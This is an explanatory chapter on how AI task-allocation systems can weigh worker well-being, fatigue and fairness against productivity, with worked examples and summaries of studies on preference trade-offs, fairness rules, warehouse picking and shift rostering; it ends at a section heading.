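Each participant made decisions about 63 of the 315 combinations. Participants read that the employee and the AI system would take equally long, that each project involved a different employee, and that the accuracy figure already reflected any effect of enjoyment on effort. Enjoyment therefore mattered mostly as an end in itself, since it couldn't improve the work further.

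Collins and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the choices:

chance of choosing the employee = σ(b + 0.09 · accuracy difference + 0.03 · enjoyment)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and b is a general leaning towards one side. If b is 0, an employee who is 10 points less accurate than the AI system and neutral about the project gets the project 29% of the time. Dividing the accuracy coefficient by the enjoyment coefficient gives the exchange rate, which before rounding was 3.46 points of enjoyment for one point of accuracy. About 35 points of enjoyment therefore made up for being 10 points less accurate.

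Participants were more willing to give up accuracy to spare an employee an unpleasant project than to offer a pleasant one. One point of accuracy was offset by 3.01 points of enjoyment for projects the employee would enjoy less than usual, and by 4.05 points for projects the employee would enjoy more than usual.

In a second experiment, 600 other participants made the same kind of choice, but each project was labelled with its importance to the organisation. The last column of the table applies the results to the claims office, where the worker is 25 points more accurate than the AI system on hard cases. It shows how much the worker would have to dislike a hard case, compared with her usual work, before these participants, if they had no general leaning, would favour the AI system.

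| Stakes | Enjoyment points per accuracy point | Dislike needed to move a hard case to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 74 points |
| Medium | 4.03 | 101 points |
| High | 6.11 | 153 points |

The scale ends at 100, so at medium or high stakes the worker would usually get the case no matter how much she disliked it. The extra weight on unpleasant work also grew with the stakes. The exchange rates for pleasant and unpleasant projects did not clearly differ at low stakes, but they differed by 2.37 points at high stakes.

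An accuracy point counted about twice as much at high stakes as at low stakes. The reward in the claims office can't reproduce this, because a correct decision earns one point whether the claim is for £200 or £200,000. A designer could multiply that point by the importance of the claim and keep the weight on well-being fixed.

Collins and colleagues also checked whether participants were just doing arithmetic with the numbers on the screen. In a follow-up, 39 people saw only positions on the two scales, without numbers. Their exchange rate was 2.85, compared with 3.23 for people who saw the same projects with numbers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

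### The same choices made by language models

A company might hand this decision to a language model, so Collins and colleagues put the same choices to 21 models, 40 times each. Most of the models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment. On projects with no stated stakes, 13 had an exchange rate that differed significantly from people's. Eight of these gave enjoyment less weight than people did, with exchange rates from about 4 to 25. GPT-5, for example, usually chose whoever was more accurate, and enjoyment made only a slight difference. The other five gave enjoyment more weight than people did. Eighteen models treated pleasant and unpleasant work differently, but six of them gave more weight to pleasant work, whereas people gave more weight to unpleasant work.

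The models also reacted more strongly to the stakes than people did. People's exchange rate rose by about 3 points from low to high stakes, while the models' median rise was 18 points. Seventeen models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low, and 19 gave it less weight than people did when the stakes were high. At high stakes, five models never chose the less accurate option for the sake of enjoyment.

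A company that tested a model only on unimportant projects could therefore conclude that it took more account of workers' enjoyment than a human manager would, then find that it ignored enjoyment on important projects. Replacing one model with another could also change how much enjoyment counts relative to productivity, even if nobody changed a weight.

Designers can't determine from the experiments what the weight should be. The participants played managers, so they had no budget to protect and no disappointed employee to face. They also knew exactly how much each employee would enjoy the project, which a real manager would have to guess. Most importantly, no worker said how much their own enjoyment was worth. The 3.46 is how much bystanders valued someone else's enjoyment, in points on a scale with no fixed relation to fatigue or pay.

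### Managers, workers, observed choices and bargaining

Managers are one obvious source for the weight a designer gives well-being, because they know what mistakes and delays cost and have to answer for them. They can also estimate part of the cost of strain. Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, quote an estimate that replacing a financial analyst costs 50% to 125% of a year's salary. If exhaustion raises the yearly chance that an analyst on £40,000 will leave by 10 percentage points, the expected cost to the employer is £2,000 to £5,000 a year. But this sum covers only the employer's loss, and it falls to zero if the analyst is just as exhausted but can't find another job. Managers also have a conflict of interest, because the company gets the extra output while the worker bears the strain.

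The workers know how the work feels and live with its consequences, which is a strong reason to ask them how much well-being is worth. But a claims handler may not know how much a wrong decision harms a customer, and if her answer sets the weight on well-being, she has no reason to keep it low. Asking her to rate tasks instead avoids some of this difficulty, but the ratings only show which tasks she prefers. If she rates fraud cases 2 and flood cases 4, the office still doesn't know how many correct decisions it should give up to spare her a fraud case.

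Observed choices reveal a price because the worker gives something up. Suppose the office offers a bonus for each extra hard case, and the worker accepts £3.50 but refuses £3. Avoiding the 0.10 of fatigue from a hard case is then worth between £3 and £3.50 to her, which puts w between 0.6 and 0.7 under the earlier reward. This method works only if she is free to refuse. The price also depends on how badly she needs the money, not just on how tiring the work is. If she fell behind on her rent and accepted £1, the office would set w at 0.2, although the case would tire her just as much. Her choices also can't reflect an injury risk she doesn't know about.

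Workers who bargain collectively, through a union for example, can refuse terms as a group, pool what they know about injuries, and negotiate how much strain to accept for pay or time off. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, which Collins and colleagues cite, already includes provisions on generative AI. But a negotiated weight also reflects which side could better withstand a strike. A majority may neglect a colleague with a bad back, and agency workers may not be represented. An engineer can also change a weight in an afternoon, much faster than the two sides can negotiate one.

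Workers are best placed to judge which tasks wear them out, and managers to judge how serious a mistake is. The exchange rate between fatigue and mistakes determines who bears the burden, so there is a stronger case for negotiating it than for trying to measure it. Negotiators would find it easier to argue about results than about w. Both sides can understand a choice between eight hard cases a day with one more mistake and twelve with no additional mistakes.

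### Multiplying goals instead of weighting them

The system that Duckworth and colleagues designed has no explicit weights. It distributes a day's work among financial analysts who check possible errors in the data behind fund prices, and it gives each analyst's set of tasks three scores:

- completion: the probability that the analyst finishes the tasks in the time available, with the most urgent ones counting for more;
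- precision: the average probability that a flagged error is real, because chasing false alarms is dull;
- preference: the analyst's average rating of the types of task, adjusted for people who rate everything high or low.

Precision and preference are the well-being objectives. The completion score also protects analysts to some extent, since it falls when someone has too much to do. The system multiplies the three scores for each analyst and then multiplies the results across the team.

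The learning method is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 500 random allocations, keeps and recombines the best ones, changes some assignments at random, and repeats this for 50 generations. Duckworth and colleagues considered using reinforcement learning instead but thought continuous feedback on well-being would be hard to get. Their system only proposes an allocation, which a manager can then change.

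Multiplying the scores still determines how much of a loss in one score a gain in another can offset. Suppose one allocation gives an analyst 0.9 for completion and 0.6 for preference, and another gives 0.8 and 0.7. If precision is the same for both, only the products of these two scores matter, and they are 0.54 and 0.56. The system therefore chooses the second allocation, which gives the analyst work they like better but are less likely to finish.

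Duckworth and colleagues cite as an advantage of multiplication that the result doesn't depend on how each person's scores are scaled. Doubling every preference score wouldn't change which allocation wins. But if the ratings ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the products would be 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 and 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, and the first allocation would win. The property comes from the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which measures each party's gain from what it would get if the talks failed. The analysts' system measures from the zero of the rating scale instead, so whoever designs the questionnaire also affects how much well-being is worth.

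The published tests used simulated tasks and analysts, drawn from typical conditions at a large asset manager. With 65 tasks and 10 analysts, the probability that everyone would finish was at least ten million times higher under the algorithm than under either of two simulated managers. One manager gave each task to the most efficient analyst until that person was overloaded, and the other gave everyone about the same number of tasks. We can infer little about real managers from this ratio, because the probability is a product of ten, one for each analyst, and falls close to zero as soon as one analyst has far too much to do. Duckworth and colleagues also generated the preference scores, so the test can't show whether real analysts would like their assignments better.

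### Weights that people can change after training

Whoever sets the weight may want to change it later. An allocator can learn a preference-conditioned policy, a single network that includes the weights in its state, instead of a separate policy for each trade-off. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random set of weights and uses them to calculate the rewards. The network gradually learns how to act under each set, and after training somebody can change the weights without retraining it.

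Alahmari and Alhalabi (2026), in *Preference-Controllable Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Task Allocation in Service Environments*, tried this in a simulated café, where a barista and a robot share 50 orders. The three goals are speed, "human touch" and equal use of the barista and the robot. The same trained policy produced these results at three settings:

| Main goal | Orders for the robot | Total service time |
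|---|---|---|
| Speed | 86% | 3,476 seconds |
| Balance | 55% | 4,207 seconds |
| Human touch | 37% | 4,415 seconds |

For comparison, the robot alone would take 3,321 seconds and the barista alone 5,241. The policy divided the work similarly when Alahmari and Alhalabi replaced the invented orders with sequences from three sets of real coffee-shop sales.

The human-touch goal is about the customers' experience and has no term for how the barista feels. A manager who raised its weight slightly to favour human service could also get the opposite for some items, because the weight appears inside the human-touch score as well as in front of it. At a weight of 0.5, serving a bagel earns 0.625 on this term if the barista does it and 0.95 if the robot does, so raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 pushes bagels towards the robot. The formula changes above 0.6, and at the human-touch setting in the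 table the barista did get most of the orders. A well-being weight needs to be checked for similar reversals across its whole range.

A simpler system has a single dial. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness*, designed a program that tells online workers when to work and when to rest. "Productive laziness" here means working when one is at one's most efficient and resting otherwise. The program uses a fixed formula instead of a learned policy:

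index = φ − (q + Q) · m · μ

Here, q is the number of tasks waiting, m is the worker's mood on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is the most tasks the worker can complete in one period. Q grows by μ each time the worker rests while tasks are waiting, and shrinks as the worker completes tasks. A higher value of the dial, φ (phi), favours rest. The program recommends work if the index is below zero and rest otherwise.

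Suppose φ is 50, and a worker with a mood of 0.5 can do 10 tasks per period and has six waiting. The index is 50 − 6 × 0.5 × 10 = 20, so the worker rests. Q then rises from 0 to 10, and if nothing else changes, the index in the next period is 50 − 16 × 0.5 × 10 = −30, so the worker starts. If φ were 100, the worker would rest for two periods before starting. The worker would start at once if φ were 50 and their mood were perfect.

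Yu and colleagues simulated 5,547 workers, taking their productivity from records released by the Chinese company Alibaba and their moods from a random-number generator. The results are relative to workers who never rest while tasks are waiting:

| φ | Effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 53% | 78% |

The first 8 points of effort saved reduced the number of completed tasks by only 1 point. The next 39 reduced it by 21, or about half a point for each point of effort. These losses are small partly because the simulation assumes that a worker whose mood is half as good completes half as many tasks with the same effort, so resting in a bad mood loses little output. If mood affected real workers' output less, the same rest would reduce output more.

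Most people wouldn't know what a φ of 50 means, but workers and managers could discuss a choice between 92% and 53% of the effort. The paper is unclear about who would make that choice. Yu and colleagues introduce φ as a value that the system's operators can set, but when they discuss the results, they describe it as a way for workers to show how much they want to rest. If operators set φ, workers can influence the schedule only by reporting their mood, whereas setting φ themselves would let them choose the trade-off.

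### Testing a weight against cases people can judge

Many people who can't say whether w should be 0.3 or 0.7 can say which of two days is worse. Knox and colleagues use such comparisons as one of eight checks for reward functions. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Staying parked is clearly better, but seven of the nine reward functions they could calculate scored the crash higher.

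The claims office could run the same check on three days, on which the worker gets none, eight or all 12 of the hard cases. Suppose the manager and the worker both prefer the day with eight. With w at 0.35, the total reward from the hard cases is 8.58 if she gets all 12 and 8.44 if she gets eight, so the reward ranks these two days in the wrong order. Raising w can't put eight first, because with any fixed weight the reward is highest at either all 12 or none. The office therefore needs a different formula or a limit.

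Knox and colleagues also calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn a higher reward than driving. For all nine rewards, this number of crashes per kilometre was higher than their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

An allocator can fail in the same way. Suppose the claims office has no fatigue term but subtracts 5 points if the worker gets a strain injury. Giving her all 12 hard cases scores 9.00 without an injury and 4.00 with one, while giving them all to the AI system scores 8.16. The two choices are equal when the chance of injury is 0.84/5, or 16.8% a day, so the allocator would keep giving her the hard cases until she was being injured almost once a week. To lower that threshold to one injury in 10,000 working days, the office would have to set the penalty at 8,400 points. A penalty of 5 may look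 large beside a reward of 1 for a correct decision, but at £50 a point it prices an injury at £250, which few people would defend. The 8,400-point penalty prices it at £420,000.

Knox and colleagues also treat overlapping reward terms as a warning sign. In the claims office with w at 0.7, each minute of the worker's time reduces the reward by 0.01 for time, 0.01 for wages and 0.007 for fatigue. A manager who looked only at w would see just the fatigue deduction, which is about a quarter of the total incentive to take work away from the worker.

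Knox and colleagues warn that trial and error can also lead a designer to overfit the reward, which means adjusting it until it works with one learning algorithm, one simulation and one length of training. The reward may then behave differently elsewhere. Booth and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this when they watched experienced designers at work. For example, an engineer might settle on a low weight for fatigue because a weak learner never discovers how to overload people, though a better learner with the same weight could.

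Later work turns the comparison of pairs into a score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward's ranking of outcomes with a person's. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Agreement on 12 pairs out of 15 gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Scores range from −1 to 1.

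In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the alignment score helps. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing on a pad. Everyone could watch 15 pairs of clips, see which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and check the reward their own weights gave each clip. Six of the 11 also saw the alignment score. Learners trained with this group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the others, and the group reported a 30% lower mental workload. With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Setting the weights was laborious either way, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

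In that study, one of the researchers acted as the expert, so there was only one set of preferences to match. An employer could ask managers and workers separately to compare pairs of working days, then score a proposed weight against each group's answers. If the weight scored 0.8 with the managers and 0.1 with the workers, more tuning could not remove the disagreement, but both groups would know which days they disagreed about.

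Managers and workers also benefit from knowing how much the exact weight matters. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied one weight at a time in simulations of arm movements, with the weight on effort ranging from 0.05 to 20. Lowering that weight did not always make the movements faster, and below 0.2 the learner could get stuck in poor patterns of movement. If an allocator makes nearly the same assignments for any w between 0.2 and 0.6, managers and workers don't need to agree on a precise value. In the claims office, they need to agree only on whether w should be above or below 0.7.

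## Dividing the burden among several workers

So far the claims office has had one worker, but most allocators assign tasks to several people. A well-being term for a group needs a rule for combining the effects on individuals. Designers often just add the effects up. The gearbox factory's reward, for example, penalises the people's total exertion, so it doesn't depend on which of them gets tired.

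### Five rules for two people

Suppose Ana and Ben share the 12 hard cases, and the office doesn't let the AI system take any. They are equally accurate and both need ten minutes per case, but each case adds 0.05 to Ana's fatigue and 0.10 to Ben's. If a worker's well-being is 1 minus their fatigue at the end of the day, the allocator could maximise:

- the sum of the two well-being scores;
- the lower of the two scores, a rule known as max-min because it maximises the minimum;
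- the Nash product, which is one score multiplied by the other;
- the sum minus a variance penalty, here twice the variance of the scores;
- the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst cases, here the lower-scoring half of the team.

| Rule | Ana's cases | Ben's cases | Ana's fatigue | Ben's fatigue | Total fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
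| Nash product | 11 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Variance penalty | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Max-min | 8 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Conditional value at risk | 8 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Each case that moves from Ana to Ben adds 0.05 to their total fatigue, so minimizing total fatigue gives Ana all 12 cases. Max-min moves cases to Ben until both are equally tired. Maximizing the Nash product gives Ana 11 cases and Ben one, because the product is then 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405, compared with 0.40 when Ana does 10 or 12.

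As with the financial analysts' scores, the best split depends on where the scale starts. If the office measured well-being as the distance below its fatigue limit of 0.8 instead of below 1, the product would be highest with ten cases for Ana. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives a version with a separate starting point for each person.

Conditional value at risk matches max-min here because the worst half of a two-person team is one person. In a team of ten, the worst fifth would be the two most tired people, and the rule would average their scores. If the "worst cases" included the whole team, the rule would lead to the same choice as the sum.

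A variance penalty on its own can reward making people worse off. Suppose Ana has done all 12 hard cases. Giving Ben 12 routine cases that the AI system could have handled, at 0.05 each, would raise his fatigue to 0.60 and eliminate the variance without helping Ana. Philosophers call this levelling down. The rule in the table avoids it because the sum would fall by 0.60 and the penalty by only 0.18.

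### Does the office exploit Ana's stamina?

When the workers' burdens are summed, giving Ana the 12 cases gets the work done with the least total burden, since they would have tired Ben twice as much. But an efficient arrangement can still take unfair advantage of someone, which is what exploitation usually means.

Compared with the split that tires them equally, Ana ends the day with 0.20 more fatigue and Ben with 0.40 less. At the earlier price of £35 per unit, Ana's loss is worth £7 and Ben's gain £14. The office could therefore give Ana £10 in extra pay or time off, and Ben's gain would still exceed the cost, but maximising the sum does not require the office to compensate her. If both earn the same salary, Ana gets more work because of her stamina and nothing in return, which is a good reason to call the arrangement exploitative. That criticism is weaker if she gets extra pay for each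 case and can refuse without consequences.

Max-min stops Ana from ending up more tired than Ben, but she still does twice as many cases. Someone who thinks colleagues should do equal amounts of work would give them six each, leaving Ana at 0.30 and Ben at 0.60. Ben could then complain that he suffers for having less stamina. The Nash product and the variance penalty give more weight to sparing Ana the more her tiredness exceeds Ben's, but she still does 11 or 10 of the 12 cases. Conditional value at risk protects her in a team of two, but in a larger team it would give her no weight whenever enough of her colleagues were more tired.

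All five rules leave out pay and consent, so they can limit how much the office relies on Ana's stamina but can't determine whether it treats her fairly.

### Choosing a point between the sum and the worst-off

Alpha fairness is a formula that combines these rules, with a parameter α that sets which one applies. It replaces each person's well-being u with u^(1−α)/(1−α), or with log u when α is 1, and adds up the results. At α = 0 this is the sum, at α = 1 it leads to the same choice as the Nash product, and as α grows it approaches max-min. Ana gets 12 cases at α = 0, 11 at α = 1, nine at α = 2 and eight at α = 6.

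The value of α is hard to choose, and few managers would have an opinion on whether it should be 2 or 6. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports the common criticism that people often can't tell in advance which α suits an application.

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes an alternative that uses max-min until this worsens the total too much, then switches to the sum. In the claims office, the equal-fatigue split produces 0.20 more total fatigue than giving Ana every case. Ana therefore gets eight cases if the office accepts an increase of up to 0.25, but all 12 if it accepts only 0.15. *Operational Research* (2023), an overview of methods for planning and allocation, suggests that people may find such a threshold easier to interpret than α. However, a small change in the threshold can move four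 cases at once.

The overview also describes how the Nash product can leave some people worse off when more options become available. Suppose the office limits everyone to eight hard cases. The Nash product then gives Ana eight. If the office drops the rule, she gets 11 and her well-being falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The sum has the same weakness, but max-min would leave her at eight.

### Sharing the lifting in a warehouse

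How much a more equal division of work reduces efficiency depends on the workplace. In *Learning Efficient and Fair Policies for Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Human-Robot Order Picking*, Smit, Bukhsh and colleagues (2024) measured this in simulated warehouses based on data from a grocery distribution centre. Robots drive to the shelves and wait for a human picker to load the goods. Whenever a picker becomes free, the allocator decides where to send them next. A box of crisps weighs about a kilogram and a pack of drinks can weigh fifteen times as much, so these decisions affect how much weight each picker lifts.

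Smit and colleagues measure unfairness as the standard deviation of the total kilograms lifted by each picker. After each decision, the allocator receives a speed reward, equal to the negative of the seconds elapsed, and a fairness reward, equal to the fall in the standard deviation. They trained policies with many different weights on the two rewards and kept those that no other policy beat on both. The small warehouse has 10 pickers and the large one 30.

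| Warehouse | Policy | Picking time (seconds) | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Speed only | 8,586 | 308 |
| Small | Compromise | 9,164 | 66 |
| Small | Fairness only | 19,962 | 61 |
| Small | Partner company's rule | 10,087 | 442 |
| Large | Speed only | 6,540 | 228 |
| Large | Compromise | 8,296 | 76 |
| Large | Fairness only | 21,525 | 51 |
| Large | Partner company's rule | 9,569 | 472 |

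In the small warehouse, the compromise policy took 6.7% longer than the fastest policy and reduced the standard deviation by 78.6%. In the large one, it took 27% longer and reduced the standard deviation by 67%. Part of that extra time seems to come from the difficulty of training in a large warehouse. When Smit and colleagues used the small warehouse's compromise policy in the large one without retraining, it took only 12% longer than the fastest policy and still reduced the standard deviation by 63%.

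Both compromises were also faster and fairer than the partner company's existing rule. Pursuing fairness alone more than doubled the picking time in the small warehouse and lowered the standard deviation by only another 5 kg.

The orders determine the total weight, so the allocator can't equalize the burden by making everyone lift more. But it can keep people at work for longer, as the fairness-only policies did. Measuring the burden in kilograms also ignores walking, awkward reaches and differences in strength, so a picker with a bad back who lifts exactly the average counts as fairly treated.

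### Sharing the work people prefer

Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, divide up preferred work instead of weight. Their system assigns workers to the machines that make car parts such as doors and hoods. For each combination of machine and part, a worker has three scores between 0 and 1:

- preference, from a questionnaire;
- resilience, from wearable sensors, with higher scores for less demanding work;
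- experience.

A mask removes assignments that a worker's medical restrictions rule out. Each assignment brings a reward equal to the weighted sum of the three scores. At the end of the schedule, the allocator also receives a fairness score:

fairness = 1 − 4 × the variance of the workers' average preference scores

If one worker's assignments average 0.8 on preference and another's average 0.4, the variance is 0.04 and the fairness score is 0.84. If both average 0.2, the score is a perfect 1, so the reward needs the preference term to prevent the system from giving everyone work they dislike. The formula also ignores how much each person works, so someone with one disliked assignment can have the same average as someone with ten.

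In test sessions covering 16 planning weeks, ten experts from the car industry rated the worker assignments 8.47 out of 10 on average. This suggests that planners would accept the schedules, but it doesn't show that the fairness term helped, because Nasuta and colleagues gave fairness the same weight in every version they tested and had no version without it to compare. They state that fairness improved over baseline methods, but they report only averages for preference, resilience and experience, which don't measure how evenly workers shared the preferred tasks. The learned policy also had no clear advantage on those averages. When the reward favoured preference, the policy averaged 0.60, the same as a simple method that always took the assignment with the highest immediate reward.

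The system sometimes moved workers to another machine in the middle of a shift, which the fairness score doesn't cover. The experts criticised these moves because they thought workers should stay where they were.

### Limiting the heaviest burdens in shift rosters

In 2026, researchers tested conditional value at risk on shift rosters, using 18 months of records from an emergency hospital in Tashkent and a mining company in Navoi, both in Uzbekistan. Each employee had a burden score that rose with night shifts, weekend shifts and short gaps between shifts. The learner's objective penalized the average burden of the most heavily burdened employees. A second penalty applied if changing only an employee's recorded gender or age would have changed their chance of getting a shift.

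The researchers compared this learner with one that had no fairness penalties and with a conventional solver. These are the results for the hospital's 142 nurses and paramedics, on three months of records that the learners had not trained on:

| Measure | Solver | Learner without fairness penalties | Learner with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed shifts | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Operating cost (thousands) | 142.5 | 144.1 | 146.8 |
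| Overtime per employee (hours) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Average burden, women | 58.2 | 56.4 | 44.9 |
| Average burden, men | 42.5 | 41.8 | 44.1 |

The heaviest individual burden was 36.5% lower than under the solver. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same burden and approaches 1 when one person has all of it, fell from 0.34 to 0.18. The solver had kept giving unpopular shifts to people with rare combinations of skills, much as optimizing the sum gives every hard case to Ana.

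The researchers emphasise a cost increase of 1.8%, which roughly matches the comparison with the other learner. Compared with the solver, costs rose by 3.0%, which is still small. The researchers' summary also lists a fall in overtime, but the detailed results in the table show a rise.

Women's average burden fell by 13.3 points and men's rose by only 1.6, so the learner did more than transfer burden from women to men. Average burden can fall only if fewer people work nights and weekends or if short gaps between shifts become rarer. The averages don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

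Removing the penalty on the heaviest burdens raised the Gini coefficient to 0.31. Removing the penalty for gender and age left the coefficient at 0.19, but the disparity between groups returned. Spreading burdens evenly among individuals therefore does not guarantee equal treatment for groups, so a designer who cares about both needs to check them separately.

A fair roster may also leave more capacity for emergencies. In a simulated two-week surge of patients, the solver quickly used up the overtime of the most efficient nurses and ran short of staff by the seventh day. The fair learner was filling more than 90% of shifts again by the third day. However, the test compared the learner only with the solver, so the result might be due entirely to the learner's ability to plan ahead rather than to its fairness penalties.

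### Hours, strain, pay or unpleasant tasks

The studies equalise different things: kilograms, preferences, and nights and weekends. These choices matter because equality in one respect often requires inequality in another. If the claims office pays £5 per hard case, no split gives Ana and Ben equal hours, equal pay and equal fatigue:

| Cases for Ana and Ben | Minutes | Pay | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
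| 6 and 6 | 60 and 60 | £30 and £30 | 0.30 and 0.60 |
| 8 and 4 | 80 and 40 | £40 and £20 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

Hours and numbers of tasks are easy to count and hard to dispute. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) sets a minimum for how equally a team's members share completed tasks, using Jain's index:

index = (sum of the task counts)² / (number of workers × sum of the squared counts)

The index is 1 when Ana and Ben take six cases each, 0.90 when Ana takes eight and Ben four, and 0.50 when Ana takes all twelve. If the office required an index of at least 0.95, Ben would have to take at least five cases, which would rule out the eight-and-four split that tires them equally. With five cases, Ben would end the day at a fatigue level of 0.50, while Ana would be at 0.35.

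Counting tasks also ignores who is good at them. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025) therefore combines the Gini coefficient of task counts with a penalty for assignments that don't match people's skills. The Gini coefficient is meant to represent the risk of burnout, although two people with the same number of tasks can have very different workloads.

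Strain is closer to what damages health, but equalising it can lower Ben's pay if the office pays by the case. Pay can compensate Ana for a tiring day but can't undo an injury. An allocator that equalised hours and fatigue could still leave one person with all the unpleasant tasks, such as calls to bereaved families, which may be short and not especially tiring. If Ana dreads these calls and Ben doesn't mind them, having Ben make them while Ana takes on a task he dislikes is better than an equal split.

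A sensible office would probably use more than one of these measures. It could limit strain for everyone, rotate the tasks that nobody wants, and pay extra to workers who still carry more of the burden.

### Equal by the end of the day or the end of the month

A hospital can't divide one night's shift equally among all its nurses, so it has to balance the burden over a longer period. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps a running total of what each participant has received and applies the fairness rule to the totals, so someone who received little yesterday can get priority today.

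A longer period gives the allocator more flexibility but also lets it overload people. Suppose Ana does all 12 hard cases on Monday and Tuesday, and Ben does all 12 on Wednesday. Each has accumulated 1.20 units of fatigue, the same as three days at 0.40. But Ben accumulated all of his in one day, well above the limit of 0.8, so the allocator needs a daily limit as well as equal totals.

Running totals are also unfair to newcomers. After 20 days at 0.40, Ana and Ben each have a total of 8.0. If a new colleague with Ben's stamina starts at zero, max-min applied to the totals gives the newcomer all 12 hard cases every day for more than six days. The same would happen to someone returning from sick leave. The office can avoid this by comparing averages per day worked, but these averages can improve simply because the most exhausted person has quit.

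### Can anyone compare Ana's fatigue with Ben's?

All of this assumes that a score of 0.40 means the same for Ana as for Ben. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that science has no way to test such comparisons, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction directly. Ben may feel worse than Ana at 0.40, or he may just give higher ratings on questionnaires. Even perfect sensor measurements of their muscles wouldn't show how bad the tiredness feels to each of them.

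The objection affects some rules more than others. The sum requires comparing one worker's gain with another's loss, such as whether sparing Ben a case helps him more than the extra case hurts Ana. If the office multiplied all of Ben's well-being scores by 0.4, the sum would switch from giving Ana all 12 cases to giving them all to Ben. Max-min requires only a judgement about who is worse off, not by how much. The Nash product needs no common unit, since rescaling Ben's scores leaves the best split unchanged. But for the same reason, it would select the same split even if each unit of fatigue really were far worse for Ben.

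One reply is that people make rough comparisons all the time and often agree. Few would doubt that a nurse who has just worked her fifth night shift in a row is worse off than a colleague who is slightly bored. An allocator can rely on clear cases like this without knowing whether Ben's 0.40 is exactly as bad as Ana's.

Another reply is that the office still has to assign the cases even if it refuses to compare Ana's fatigue with Ben's. Relative to the 8–4 split, giving each person six cases raises Ben's fatigue by 0.20 and lowers Ana's by 0.10. Choosing the equal split without asking which change matters more still accepts that trade. Counting kilograms or hours makes the allocation easier to check, but somebody still has to decide that equal kilograms are fair to people with different bodies.

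A third approach counts cases of envy, in which an employee prefers a colleague's roster to their own. It uses only each person's own preferences, so nobody has to compare two people's feelings. The hospital's solver produced more than 1,200 such cases among the 20,022 possible pairings of one employee with another, and the learner with fairness penalties reduced them to 415.

In the claims office's 8–4 split, Ana envies Ben because four cases would tire her less than eight. Pay can remove the envy. Suppose avoiding a case is worth £1.75 to Ana and £3.50 to Ben. With a bonus of £2.50 per case, Ana prefers her eight cases to Ben's four, and Ben prefers his four to her eight. The office only needs to know what payment each would accept, though if Ana is short of money, she may accept too little to make up for the burden of the work.

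## Harms and benefits that arrive later

A bonus of £2.50 a case can pay Ana for tiredness she feels the same afternoon. Other effects of an assignment take months or years to appear. A tendon may fail after thousands of similar movements, none of which did the damage alone. Burnout, a state of exhaustion and detachment that follows long stress at work, also builds up slowly. A worker resigns on a particular day, but the assignments that led to the resignation may go back a year, and the cost of finding a replacement usually comes out of a different budget.

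Lost skill can stay hidden even longer. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* points out that a junior analyst's memo looks the same whether she wrote it unaided or with a lot of help from AI. Rewarding finished memos treats both ways of working equally, or favors the assisted one because it is faster, even though she learns to spot a bad analysis by working unaided.

A reward given for each task leaves out all of these effects. The designer can add a penalty on the day a worker is injured or resigns, but the allocator then has to link that penalty to decisions it made long before, and the discount factor may have shrunk the penalty to almost nothing.

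### What a distant harm weighs today

A harm that arrives n decisions from now counts for γⁿ times its size. For a harm of size 10 that arrives 100 decisions later:

- at γ = 0.9, the present weight is 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0003;
- at γ = 0.99, it is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7.

At γ = 0.99, the allocator's effective horizon is about 100 decisions, or about three days in the claims office, which makes 32 decisions a day. A year of 250 working days contains 8,000 decisions, so a harm of size 10 a year away is discounted to about 10⁻³⁴. Giving that harm about half its full weight would require a γ of 0.99991. If the office handled twice as many claims with the same γ, the allocator's horizon would be half as long in calendar time.

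Raising γ that far makes learning harder because the return for one assignment then includes thousands of later rewards, most of which the assignment did not affect. The learner therefore needs far more experience to tell a harmful assignment from an unlucky one.

If the office knows the risk, it can avoid the problem by subtracting the expected harm from the reward on the day of the exposure. Suppose the penalty for an injury is 8,400 points, as calculated earlier, and a day with all 12 hard cases adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of one. The office can subtract 8,400/5,000 = 1.68 points that same day, twice the 0.84 points it gains by giving those cases to the worker instead of the AI system. Discounting then doesn't reduce the penalty, because it applies on the day of the decision. The weakness of this method is that the 1 in 5,000 figure has to come from injury research, since the allocator will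 rarely see enough injuries to estimate it.

### Charging for the level, the change or the peak of fatigue

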